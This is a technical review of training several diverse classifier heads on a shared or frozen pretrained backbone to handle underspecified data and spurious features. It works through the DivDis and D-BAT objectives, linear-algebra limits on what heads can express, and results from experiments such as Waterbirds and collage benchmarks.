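# Training several different heads on one frozen pretrained network

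## What does it mean to train several different heads on one pretrained network?

A neural network that classifies images usually has two parts. A large *backbone* turns each image into a vector of numbers, called features, and a small *head*, often a single linear layer, turns the features into an answer. Several heads can share one backbone. If training rewards the heads for giving different answers on unfamiliar images, they may learn different rules for the same task, which is useful when both the right rule and a wrong one fit the training data.

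### One set of photographs, two rules

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could label all of them correctly by recognising the animal or by using only the ground. These two methods would give different labels to a cow in the desert, but the training set has no such picture. Testing on photographs held back from the same collection would not tell the methods apart, because the cows in them also stand on grass and the camels on sand.

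Each of these rules is a *hypothesis*, and data that several hypotheses fit equally well are *underspecified*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the word to the whole training procedure: it is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the familiar kind. Lee and colleagues write the set of such predictors as

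F^ε = { f : L(f) ≤ ε },

where L(f) is the average loss of rule f on the training distribution and ε is a small tolerance. The labelled data give no reason to prefer one member of this set to another. Cows and camels are the extreme case, *complete correlation*: the *spurious feature* (the ground) predicts every label as well as the *intended feature* (the animal), so the wrong rule belongs to the set even at ε = 0. Medical data can come close to this. In one collection of chest X-rays that Lee and colleagues discuss, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest, and a classifier that has learned to spot drains does worse on the patients who still need treatment.

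Ordinary training returns one rule from the set, and its tendency to return the simplest is called *simplicity bias*. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) asks, "If grass is always present, why pay attention to the cow?" The bias arises partly because each example contributes a correction to the weights that shrinks to almost nothing once the network gets that example right.

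*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows how strong the bias can be. It counts a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to classify as well as that feature allows. In one of its datasets, each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with zeros always beside cars and ones always beside trucks. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy by using the digit alone, and randomising the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. The networks ignored the photographs even though one of the four scored 95.4% when it had only the photographs to learn from. In a synthetic dataset, small networks even relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored more complex ones that were always right.

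*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for a small case, a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The true label is −x₁x₂, so the network has to combine two entries to get it, but x₃ alone equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If λ falls faster than 1/log d, then with high probability accuracy goes to 1 on the examples where the shortcut holds and to 0 on those where it fails, even with about as much data as would teach the network the true rule if x₃ carried no information. The proof covers only near-complete correlation between x₃ and the label. For a fixed share of counterexamples, the paper has only preliminary evidence, in which the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut.

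Training again with a new *random seed*, that is, new starting weights and a new order of examples, may produce a different model, but the evidence is mixed. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks, and the combination still relied on the simplest feature alone. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, likewise warn that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models. Seemingly in contrast, D'Amour and colleagues found that models in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing behaved differently under tests that imitate deployment, even though they differed in little more than the seed and scored alike on held-out data. The results probably differ because Shah and colleagues built datasets in which one feature is far simpler than the rest, whereas in practical systems many rules are nearly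 tied and chance decides between them. In both cases, nothing steers the reruns towards the animal rule.

### Four arrangements

Few people train a large backbone from scratch for each new task. They usually adapt one that has already gone through *pretraining* on a large general collection of data. *Fine-tuning* continues to adjust the backbone's weights on the new task. The alternative is to keep the backbone *frozen* and train only the heads on top of it. A linear head k computes the scores Wₖφ(x) + bₖ, where φ(x) is the backbone's feature vector for input x. With a frozen backbone, training changes only Wₖ and bₖ.

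Several hypotheses can therefore share much of a network or none of it. "Ensemble" and "multi-head" have loose meanings in the literature, so four different arrangements are easy to confuse.

| Arrangement | What the members share | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | No weights during training | All weights of every member |
| Heads on a backbone still in training | The backbone | The backbone and all heads |
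| Heads on a frozen backbone | The backbone | The heads only |
| Low-rank adapters on a frozen backbone | The backbone's original weights | One adapter per member, usually with its own head |

The two best-known methods for finding different hypotheses are in the first two rows. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), trains separate networks one after another. DivDis, from Lee and colleagues, trains one backbone and all its heads together. Its loss updates the backbone through the heads, so training can change the features in ways that let the heads disagree. With a frozen backbone, a second head has to learn its rule from existing features. The success of DivDis is therefore weak evidence about frozen backbones, even though both setups put several heads on a shared backbone.

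A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) is a compromise between training only separate heads and training separate networks. It adds a small trainable change, the product of two thin matrices, to a frozen weight matrix. This gives each member slightly different features with far fewer trainable parameters than a separate network.

Pretraining a network and sharing it between tasks are separate choices. Independent networks can all start from the same pretrained weights and share nothing afterwards, and a shared backbone can start from random weights. A comparison between shared and separate networks that also changes the starting weights cannot separate the effect of sharing from the effect of pretraining.

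The most obvious reason to share a network is to save computation and memory, which grow in proportion to the number of members when each is an independent network. DivDis needs one network and one training run however many heads it has. Lee and colleagues say each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, mainly because it also processes a batch of unlabelled images. A frozen backbone reduces computation further, since it can compute the features of each image once and every head can reuse them. But the heads may be redundant. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that heads on a frozen backbone receive the same features, labels and loss, so ordinary training can lead them to similar functions even when their weights differ.

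### Two ways to reward difference

A *diversity objective* is an extra term in the loss that rewards hypotheses for differing. In both DivDis and D-BAT, this term is computed on *target data*, usually unlabelled inputs from the situations where the model will be used. For cows and camels, these might be photographs of either animal on either kind of ground. Every head still has to fit the labelled training photographs.

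DivDis penalises the *mutual information* between the predictions of two heads:

MI(f₁, f₂) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / ( p₁(a) · p₂(b) ) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of answers. p(a, b) is the share of target inputs on which head 1 answers a and head 2 answers b, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares for each head alone. Knowing one head's answer should not help predict the other's.

Suppose the target data contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. An animal head and a ground head then produce each of the four pairs of answers a quarter of the time, so the mutual information between their answers is zero. Two animal heads always agree, so their mutual information is log 2, about 0.69, the maximum for two yes-or-no answers. It is also log 2 for an animal head and a head that always contradicts it. Lee and colleagues intend this, because a rule and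 its exact opposite rely on the same feature.

There is a cheap way to cheat. A head that answers "cow" to every target photograph has zero mutual information with any other head, and so DivDis has an optional second term that keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix p(y), for example the one in the training labels. The full loss is

Σ (training loss of head i) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL( pᵢ ‖ p(y) ),

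where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two extra terms.

D-BAT asks for disagreement directly. It trains a first network h₁ in the usual way, and then a second network h₂ on the training loss plus α times the following penalty, summed over the target inputs x:

A(x) = −log [ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ].

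Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to class 0 on input x, the other terms are defined likewise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. D-BAT therefore trains the second network to give a different answer from the first on each target input. If both are 99% sure of the same class, the penalty is about 3.9, and if they are 99% sure of opposite classes, it is about 0.02. Pagliardini and colleagues derived a version that trains both networks at once, but found it unstable and switched to training them in sequence.

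The D-BAT and DivDis objectives need different target data. If the target set contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal rule and the ground rule contradict each other on every picture. D-BAT is designed to find such a pair, but DivDis rejects it because the mutual information between the two rules is at its maximum. If the target set is balanced across all four combinations of animal and ground, the same two rules suit DivDis, but D-BAT pushes the second network to contradict the first even on cows on grass, where the first is right according to the training labels.

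*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for linear classifiers on a two-dimensional problem of the same kind, assuming the first classifier has learned the spurious rule. D-BAT recovers the intended rule when the spurious one is always wrong on the target data, and a sequential version of DivDis recovers it when the spurious rule is right half the time. Pagliardini and colleagues had called mutual information theoretically the wrong measure, based on a test with target data where the spurious rule is always wrong. Their test is sound, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion.

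A flexible enough network may also produce disagreement without learning a new rule, by learning to tell target pictures from training pictures and reversing its answers on the target pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce different features when this is easier to learn.

Yunis objects to requiring target data, since a designer may not know in advance where the model will be used. Yunis's thesis instead trains a series of networks and prevents each new one from using the main directions in its predecessors' weights. On the digits-and-photographs data, the later networks did come to rely on the photographs. The procedure failed on larger image networks, where a different diversity loss helped. In language modelling, none of the diversity losses Yunis tried beat a plain ensemble of networks with different seeds. So far, then, the benefits of target data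 have been hard to get without them.

### Choosing a head, and two claims to test

Once the heads differ, someone has to choose one. Lee and colleagues label a few target inputs on which the heads disagree most, then keep the head that classifies the most of these inputs correctly. A person can also compare maps of the image regions each head relies on, and keep the head that relies on the animal.

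People who put several heads on one pretrained backbone assume that sharing it makes different hypotheses easier to find and requires less computation. Sharing almost certainly saves computation, but it is less clear that it makes the hypotheses easier to find. Pretraining on varied images may have produced features for both animals and ground, so that a second head only needs to weight them differently. But the shared features may also lead all the heads to the same answer.

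Pagliardini and colleagues made the opposing claim that the pretrained features limit which hypotheses any head can find. They were criticizing an earlier method by Damien Teney and others that placed its classifiers on a fixed encoder, another name for a frozen backbone. They argued that if simplicity bias had led the encoder to discard a feature during pretraining, no classifier on top could use it. Choosing among the heads afterwards would not recover the feature because, as Benoit and colleagues point out, the choice is limited to the hypotheses that training has found.

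## Which hypotheses can a head on frozen features express?

Pagliardini and colleagues objected that no head can use a feature that the backbone has discarded. A little algebra shows how much this limits linear heads. Suppose a task has two answers, +1 and −1. A linear head is a list of weights w, one per feature. Its score on an input x is w·φ(x), which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, and its answer is the sign of the score. Adding a feature that always equals 1 gives the head a bias. Linear heads on the same frozen backbone can differ only in w.

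### Heads with the same training scores

Suppose two heads, w and w′, give identical scores on every training input. Their difference v = w − w′ then satisfies v·φ(xᵢ) = 0 for each training input xᵢ, which means that v is orthogonal (at right angles) to every training feature vector. It is also orthogonal to everything in the *span* of those vectors, that is, to every weighted sum of them. Now take a new input x and split its features into two parts,

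φ(x) = p + r,

where p lies in the span and r is orthogonal to it. The scores of the two heads on x differ by v·p + v·r, and v·p is zero, so the whole difference is v·r. If r = 0, the heads must agree on x. If r is not zero, adding c·r to a head changes its score on x by c‖r‖² and leaves all its training scores alone, so a second head can give x any score at all.

Two heads with the same training scores can therefore differ on a cow in the desert only if the picture's features lie partly outside the span of the training features. Enough varied data prevents this. With 2,048 features and 5,000 varied photographs, the training features will usually span all 2,048 dimensions, and then only one head has any given set of training scores. But if some features are completely correlated, the heads can still differ however many photographs there are. If one feature measured the animal exactly and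 another measured the ground exactly, the two would rise and fall together in every training photograph, and the training features would never span the direction in which they differ.

### Heads with the same training labels

A classifier does not have to match scores, only signs, and this leaves more room. A head w fits the training labels yᵢ if yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ)) > 0 for every i. Assume that at least one head does. Farkas' lemma, a century-old result about systems of linear inequalities, then settles which answers on a new input are still open. Every head that fits the training labels gives x a nonnegative score exactly when

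φ(x) = a₁y₁φ(x₁) + … + aₙyₙφ(xₙ), with every aᵢ ≥ 0.

If φ(x) is such a combination, its score under any head w that fits the training data is a sum of the positive numbers yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ)) with nonnegative weights. Conversely, these combinations form a cone with its tip at the origin. If φ(x) lies outside the cone, some flat surface through the origin has the cone on one side and φ(x) strictly on the other. The vector v perpendicular to that surface, pointing toward the cone's side, is a head that gives x a negative score and gets no training input wrong, although it may score some of them exactly zero. Adding a small positive multiple of a head that fits removes the zeros and keeps the score of x negative.

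Every head that fits the training labels outputs +1 if φ(x) is a nonzero vector in the cone, and −1 if −φ(x) is. On any other input, some fitting heads output +1 and others −1. Every fitting head classifies a picture as a cow if its features are the average of several training cows' features. The same is true if its features equal twice a training cow's minus a training camel's, since they then lie on the line from the camel to the cow, beyond the cow. A diversity objective can make heads disagree on such pictures only by making at least one of them misclassify a training example.

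### A worked example

Suppose that each input has a background g and a shape b, each either +1 or −1. In training they always agree, and the label is their common value. The designer wants the shape. The backbone computes two features,

φ = (3g, b),

so the background takes up three times as much of the feature vector as the shape. Training contains only the vectors (3, 1), labelled +1, and (−3, −1), labelled −1. A head scores exactly +1 on the first and −1 on the second if

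3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Many heads satisfy this equation. Their score on the conflict input g = −1, b = +1, with features (−3, 1), is −3w₁ + w₂ = 1 − 6w₁, which can be any number depending on w₁. Farkas' lemma also shows that the training data don't determine the sign of this score, because multiplying each training vector by its label gives (3, 1) both times, and neither (−3, 1) nor its opposite is a nonnegative multiple of (3, 1).

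| Input (g, b) | Features | Background head (⅓, 0) | Least-norm head (0.3, 0.1) | Shape head (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1), in training | (3, 1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | (3, −1) | +1 | +0.8 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | (−3, 1) | −1 | −0.8 | +1 |
| (−1, −1), in training | (−3, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The head (0.3, 0.1) has the smallest norm, or length, of all the heads on the line, about 0.32. It scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 on the conflict input, so it follows the background. The shape head scores +1 there, but its norm is 1. Any head on the line that follows the shape on this input needs w₁ below 1/6, and so a norm above about 0.53. A training procedure that favours small weights will not select any of these heads unless another term in the loss offsets their larger norm.

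The conflict vector (−3, 1) is the sum of p = −0.8 × (3, 1) and r = (−0.6, 1.8), where r is orthogonal to the training features. The least-norm head has no weight along r, because weight there would increase its norm without changing the training scores. The shape head is the least-norm head plus half of r, which raises the conflict vector's score by 1.8.

If we delete b from the features, only 3g remains, so the single weight must be 1/3 and every head scores −1 on the conflict input. Pagliardini and colleagues had this case in mind, and no diversity objective can change that score.

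Much milder changes to the features also matter. With features (g, b), the least-norm head is (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0 on the conflict input. With (g, 3b), it is (0.1, 0.3) and classifies that input by shape. A head can express the same rules on all three versions of the features, since it can undo any rescaling by adjusting its weights, but the least-norm head's rule changes from background to a tie to shape.

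Overlap between features can be worse than a difference in scale. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) studies when a linear head can read one property out of a vector that stores many. Mainly, the direction storing the property must be nearly orthogonal to the heads that read the *other* properties. Suppose the backbone stores the shape almost along the background's direction, with φ = (3g + b, 0.1b). To ignore the background, a shape head needs a zero as its first weight, so it must be (0, 10), which has a norm of 10. The least-norm head has a norm of 0.25, and its output still follows the background when the two conflict. A linear head can therefore read the shape perfectly from these features, but only with a weight vector forty times as long as the least-norm head's.

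The background and shape heads also meet DivDis's criterion, since the four inputs in the table are balanced and the two heads' answers on them are independent. The least-norm head gives the same answers as the background head, so DivDis would reject that pair. Adding a bias allows two more rules that fit the training labels, one that answers +1 if either property is +1 and one that answers +1 only if both are. Each is statistically dependent on every other rule, so the background and shape rules remain the only independent pair. With so few features and a balanced target set, requiring independence therefore picks out the intended rule.

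Training can favor the larger of two features even when they are not completely correlated. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear task whose inputs are (B·z, y, noise), where y is the label, z is a shortcut that equals the label 90% of the time, and B makes the shortcut large. The weights (0, 1, 0, …, 0) solve the task perfectly. With B = 10, 300 input dimensions and 1,000 examples, ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time.

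This again happens because ordinary training approaches the shortest head that scores at least 1 on the correct side of every example. That head uses the shortcut where it works and memorises the noise in the few examples where the shortcut fails. Puli and colleagues prove that such a head is shorter than any that relies mainly on y, provided that B and the number of dimensions are large enough and exceptions to the shortcut are rare. This can happen even with fewer weights than examples, so excess parameters are not the cause.

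Their remedy is a loss that pushes all training scores towards the same size. They prove that, with more examples than dimensions, a head with equal scores on all examples must rely on y alone. This follows from the span argument, since the noisy training vectors span the whole space and only one head can have those scores. The result requires at least one example in which the shortcut fails. The worked example has none, so every head on the line 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 has equal scores and the loss can't distinguish between them. People turn to target data in this situation.

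### More features than examples

The worked example has two features, whereas real backbones often have thousands, and then heads can express too much. Thomas Cover counted in 1965 how many labellings of N points a linear head can produce. If the feature vectors are in *general position*, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent, where d is the number of features, the count is

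C(N, d) = 2 × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1) ],

where each term in the brackets is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose that many items from N − 1. When N is at most d, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes, the total is 2ᴺ, which is every possible labelling. Now count the training and target inputs together. With 2,048 features, 200 labelled photographs and 1,000 target photographs, linear heads can fit all the training labels and still give the target photographs any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers. Almost none of these correspond to anything a person would call a rule.

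Heads keep some of this freedom beyond N = d. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) uses the same theorem to show that the expected largest number of randomly labelled points a linear head can separate is 2d. When N is well above 2d, heads are heavily constrained. With three features and 100 inputs, they can produce only 9,902 of about 10³⁰ possible labellings. A large target set is therefore useful because it restricts how heads with a limited number of features can disagree on it.

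The count also gives a rough estimate of how often the training labels leave a new point's label ambiguous. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) presents Cover's result that, for a labelling drawn at random from those that linear heads can produce, a new point is ambiguous with probability C(N, d−1)/C(N, d). For large d, this probability stays near 1 up to 2d training examples, then approaches 1/(N/d − 1), which is a half at 3d examples and a tenth at 11d. A backbone with 2,048 features would need more than 4,096 examples before the training labels were at all likely to determine a new point's label. Real labels are not random draws, so these figures are only a guide.

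General position is also a strong assumption. It fails in the worked example because two of the four vectors are opposites of the other two. Without a bias, linear heads produce 4 labellings of these vectors instead of the 8 that Cover's formula gives. Häberle and Bölcskei extend the theory to data that occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Roughly, the number of dimensions the data span replaces d, so a backbone with thousands of features can behave like a much smaller one. They also consider a new point from a part of the data whose features the training features do not span. Such a point is ambiguous with probability 1, however large the training set. For example, if the features of cows on sand include a direction missing from every training photograph, adding more photographs of cows on grass will not determine how to label cows on sand.

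Benoit and colleagues prove that training many heads and requiring them all to differ does not necessarily help. For N target inputs, they construct 2N − 1 hypotheses, none more than 50% accurate, of which any two agree on at most half the inputs. They start from an error-correcting code called a Hadamard code. A Hadamard code of length N is a set of 2N strings of N binary symbols, any two of which differ in at least N/2 places. Each string represents one labelling of the target inputs. They pick one string, find the places where it differs from the intended labels, and flip those places in *every* string. The chosen string now equals the intended labels, and any two strings still differ in as many places as before. All the other strings therefore differ from the intended labels in at least half the places, so they are at most 50% accurate. Removing the intended labelling leaves the 2N −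 1 hypotheses.

Four target photographs are enough to see it. Let the intended labels be + + − −. The other seven labellings are

− − + +, + + + +, − − − −, + − + −, − + − +, + − − +, − + + −.

Any two of the seven labellings agree on at most two photographs. The first is wrong on all four, and each of the other six is right on exactly two. Such codes exist whenever N is a power of 2 but not for every N, so the proof is a little narrower than the proposition, which applies to any N. The first labelling is more useful than its accuracy suggests, since anyone who checked a few labels could reverse it, but discarding it still leaves 2N − 2 hypotheses that are no more accurate than chance.

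This result is only about existence, and training might never find such a set. Whether it applies depends on which labellings the heads can express. If the features are in general position and outnumber the training and target inputs combined, linear heads can produce every labelling in the construction while fitting all the training labels. With fewer features, they may not be able to. In the two-dimensional problem where Benoit and colleagues compare D-BAT and DivDis, a linear classifier is described by a single angle, so only one classifier can fit the training labels and agree with the first on exactly half the target inputs.

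Heads can also differ in ways that don't change their answers on the data of interest. Teney and colleagues look for models whose *input gradients*, the directions in which a small change of input affects the score most, are orthogonal. The number of such models grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but many of them give the same answers on every natural image because they differ only in directions in which natural images do not vary. Teney and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the gradients close to directions in which natural images do vary. For a linear head on frozen features, the gradient with respect to the features is the weight vector w. Two heads with very different weight vectors can still give the same answers on all the target data, so a diversity term should compare answers rather than weights.

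Frozen features must therefore contain the intended rule, or no head can express it. They must also make the rule easy to find, so that a head can implement it with fairly small weights and can fit few meaningless labellings just as easily. Adding features helps with the first requirement but can hurt the second. Benoit and colleagues likewise conclude that diversity has to be combined with a learning algorithm already biased towards the right kind of rule, and in their experiments the choice of pretraining mattered a great deal.

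### Heads with a hidden layer

Some of these limits apply only to linear heads. A head with one hidden layer takes several weighted sums of the features, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and applies a linear head to the results. If the hidden layer is fixed, its outputs are a new set of features, and the span and Farkas arguments still hold for them. If training also adjusts the hidden layer, two heads can match on every training input and still differ on inputs inside the span of the original features. The only limit that remains is the weaker one that inputs with identical features get identical outputs. This limit still decides the case with b deleted, because the conflict input then has the feature −3, the same as a training input labelled −1. Any head that fits the training labels, whatever its size, therefore classifies the conflict input as −1.

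A hidden layer helps when the features contain the information needed for the intended rule, but not in a form a linear head can use. Suppose the backbone computes g and the product gb. The shape b can still be recovered, because g × gb = b, but no linear head can follow it on all four inputs, even with a bias. A head with a hidden layer can, since b = |g + gb| − 1, and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. Applying an increasing function to a linear head's single score would not be enough, because the boundary between the two answers would still be flat. Similarly, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* finds that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to a linear head does not significantly increase the number of features that a model can store for it to read.

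A hidden layer lets a head express more rules than a linear head can, but it does not necessarily make training likely to find the harder ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) study networks with one hidden layer, partly because they can serve as heads on pretrained models. They consider data in which a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes perfectly, while other coordinates separate them just as well but require a nonlinear boundary. They prove that an extremely wide network trained on such data depends only on the first coordinate, however many of the others there are, under technical conditions that include the convergence of training. The assumptions are restrictive, especially that the coordinates vary independently within each class, but Shah and colleagues observed the same exclusive reliance on the simplest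 feature in small fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

Morwani and colleagues respond by removing from the inputs the main directions that the first network used, then training a second network. In the worked example, this succeeds if the first head is the background head (⅓, 0), because removing its direction leaves only the shape. If the first head is the least-norm head (0.3, 0.1), removing its direction reduces both training vectors to zero, so the second head has nothing to learn from.

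## Is it easier to find different hypotheses with a shared backbone than with separate networks?

We can work out algebraically which rules a head can express, but we need experiments to find out which of those rules it learns in training. These experiments differ in whether the hypotheses share a backbone, whether the backbone was pretrained, and whether the loss includes a diversity objective. Most published comparisons change at least two of these at once, and several also give only one of the methods unlabelled target data.

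### Two heads against two networks

The most striking result for a shared backbone comes from Lee and colleagues, who used the Waterbirds dataset. Each of its 4,795 training images shows a waterbird or a landbird pasted onto a photograph of water or land, and the background matches the bird in all but 240. Lee and colleagues removed those 240, so that the background predicted every label, and trained one backbone with two heads and the DivDis loss. They used the dataset's validation images, where bird and background often conflict, as unlabelled target data. They chose between the heads using 16 labelled target images.

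DivDis reached 82.4% *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Two independent networks, followed by the same selection step, reached 36.0%, which is worse than guessing.

The independent pair, however, had no diversity objective and wasn't trained on the target images. Both networks presumably learned the background rule, so choosing between them could not help much. The 46-point gap is good evidence that a diversity objective with suitable target data works, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a backbone. Lee and colleagues don't report results for two independent networks trained with the same mutual-information loss, or for two heads trained without it. Their search over the strength of the diversity term on the ordinary Waterbirds data starts at 1, so it doesn't include a run without the term either.

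There are two smaller difficulties. Lee and colleagues trained every weight of the backbone instead of freezing it, and they don't state its architecture for Waterbirds or whether it was pretrained. Also, their single ordinary network scored only 7.0% in the worst group, while an ordinary ensemble of two scored 34.8%. Averaging two networks that follow the background should not help that much, so the baselines may have differed in other ways too.

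Lee and colleagues also tried the older diversity objective from *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) on the same data. With two members it reached 33.4%, no better than the ordinary ensemble. Using only two members was a hard test for this objective, because it uses no target data and *Evading the Simplicity Bias* trained up to 96 models at a time.

One baseline, *deep feature reweighting*, resembles training on a frozen backbone. It trains an ordinary network and then retrains only the last layer, using labelled target images balanced across the groups. With 128 such labels, it still did worse than DivDis with 4. Either the ordinary network had learned poor features for recognising the birds, or 128 examples were too few to weight those features correctly. In either case, it helped to apply the diversity objective while the features were still forming.

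A much simpler experiment shows that the mutual-information loss does not always need a trainable backbone. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on points in a plane, using training data that did not determine the angle of the boundary. The heads spread out over the whole range of boundaries that fitted the data. Each head took the two coordinates directly as input, so the features were fixed. Because there were only two features, nearly every way for the heads to disagree was meaningful. By the counting argument, there are many more meaningless ways to disagree when there are thousands of features.

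### Four pictures in one

A better test of sharing uses *collages*, which Teney and colleagues built from four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a garment and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures predict the label. Each of four test sets keeps one picture predictive and randomises the other three, so a model that ignores the predictive picture scores about 50%. The reported accuracy for each test set is that of the best model in the collection, which assumes that someone could identify that model.

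Teney and colleagues used small, fully connected networks that read the pixels directly, with no pretraining and no shared weights. Thirty-two of them, trained in the ordinary way from different seeds, scored 99.7% on the digits and between 50.0% and 51.2% on everything else. The researchers then added a penalty on every pair of models,

λ Σ ∇gᵢ(x) · ∇gⱼ(x),

where the sum runs over the training inputs and ∇gᵢ(x) is the input gradient of model i. The penalty is large when two models are sensitive to the same changes. With it, the best of 32 models scored 95.6% on digits, 81.8% on house numbers, 69.2% on garments and 61.1% on vehicles. Only the objective changed here, so separate networks can find all four rules without target data if the loss rewards them for differing.

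Lee and colleagues ran DivDis on the same task and also tried the gradient penalty on models that shared all their weights except the last layer. The last row of the table gives a rough ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on data in which only one picture was informative.

| Method | Members | Parameters | Digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
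| Gradient penalty, separate networks | 16 | 54,304 | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Gradient penalty, shared weights | 16 | 3,904 | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| DivDis, shared weights | 4 | 3,496 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Ceiling | one per picture | – | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

DivDis with four heads roughly matched 16 separate networks while using about a fifteenth of the parameters. Each separate network has 3,394 parameters, but only 34 are in the last layer, so an extra head adds only 34. DivDis's advantage in accuracy is less clear. Its lead on house numbers is well within the variation between runs, and its best head barely recognised vehicles. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the gradient penalty, 16 separate networks scored 99.7%, 86.3%, 65.9% and 60.8%, beating DivDis on everything except garments, where the two were level.

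DivDis also had an advantage in data. Its target set contained unlabelled collages in which the four pictures varied independently, while the gradient penalty used only training collages, in which the pictures always agree. The comparison therefore shows that a shared backbone can support several rules with little extra computation, but not that sharing made the rules easier to find.

The first two rows of the table come much closer to isolating the effect of sharing, because they have the same objective, data and number of members. With a shared backbone, the gradient penalty found only the digit, and using 32 heads worked no better than using 16. The reimplementation worked well with separate networks, so a fault in the code probably doesn't explain the result.

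This is evidence against sharing, but the gradient penalty can also fail with separate networks. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, 16 separate networks trained with the penalty also fell to about chance on everything except the digit, while DivDis hardly changed. Pagliardini and colleagues tested the penalty with two classifiers on images that paired two handwritten digits, one easier to classify than the other. The classifiers read the pixels directly in one experiment and shared a small convolutional encoder in the other. Neither experiment produced a classifier that learned the harder digit well without losing accuracy elsewhere.

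### Why sharing can defeat one objective and suit another

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues explain why gradient penalties and trainable shared backbones do not mix. The backbone can put the same information into several features, and each head can then use a different copy. Suppose d is +1 or −1 according to the digit, and the backbone learns to compute

φ(x) = (d, d).

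A head with weights (1, 0) and a head with weights (0, 1) have orthogonal gradients with respect to these features, so the penalty on the pair is zero. But both heads score d on every input, because both features equal d. Copying the digit feature is easier than learning to read house numbers, so training is likely to produce the copy.

Measuring the gradients at the pixels closes this loophole, but sharing a backbone still restricts the heads. The last hidden layer of the collage network has 16 units, and each head's pixel gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of those units. If all 16 respond only to the digit, so does every head. Separate networks don't have this bottleneck, but they can still keep the penalty low by using different pixels of the same digit, which helps explain why the method needs so many models.

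The DivDis loss compares the heads' answers on the target data, not their gradients. On a balanced set of target collages, the two heads above always agree, so their mutual information stays at its maximum however many copies of d the backbone makes. The loss can fall only if the answers change, which can happen if the backbone builds features for another picture. Sharing a backbone therefore creates no new way for two copies of one rule to satisfy this loss. It may even help, because any feature the backbone builds for one head becomes available to the others, although I know of no measurement that isolates this benefit.

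A frozen backbone cannot create duplicate features during training, which is why Teney and colleagues recommend their penalty for frozen features and advise against fine-tuning a shared backbone with it. Freezing also prevents training with DivDis from creating new features. Results from trainable shared backbones therefore do not carry over to frozen ones under either objective.

### Heads on frozen features

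In their 2021 paper, Teney and colleagues ran two experiments on frozen backbones. Both used no target data and 64 heads, each a small network with two hidden layers. Within each experiment, only the gradient penalty varied.

The task in the first dataset, Biased Activity Recognition, is to identify which of six activities a photograph shows. Each activity has a typical setting in training and a different one in testing. For example, climbers are on rock in training and on ice in testing. The backbone was a pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The penalty raised the accuracy of the best head from 64.9% to 67.1%.

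Diversity probably does not explain this gain. The average head improved from 62.0% to 64.4%, slightly more than the best head did, so the best did not pull further ahead of the rest. Two penalties that do not compare heads, one on the size of the gradients and one on the size of the scores, both brought the best head to 67.0%. Teney and colleagues suggest that more complex rules work better on this dataset, in which case anything that pushes heads away from the simplest rule would help. They also tuned the strength of each penalty on the test data, while the plain heads had no such tuning.

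The evidence from PACS is a little stronger. This dataset contains seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Teney and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on three styles, froze it, trained the heads on the same three, and tested them on the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of test style, the best head's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

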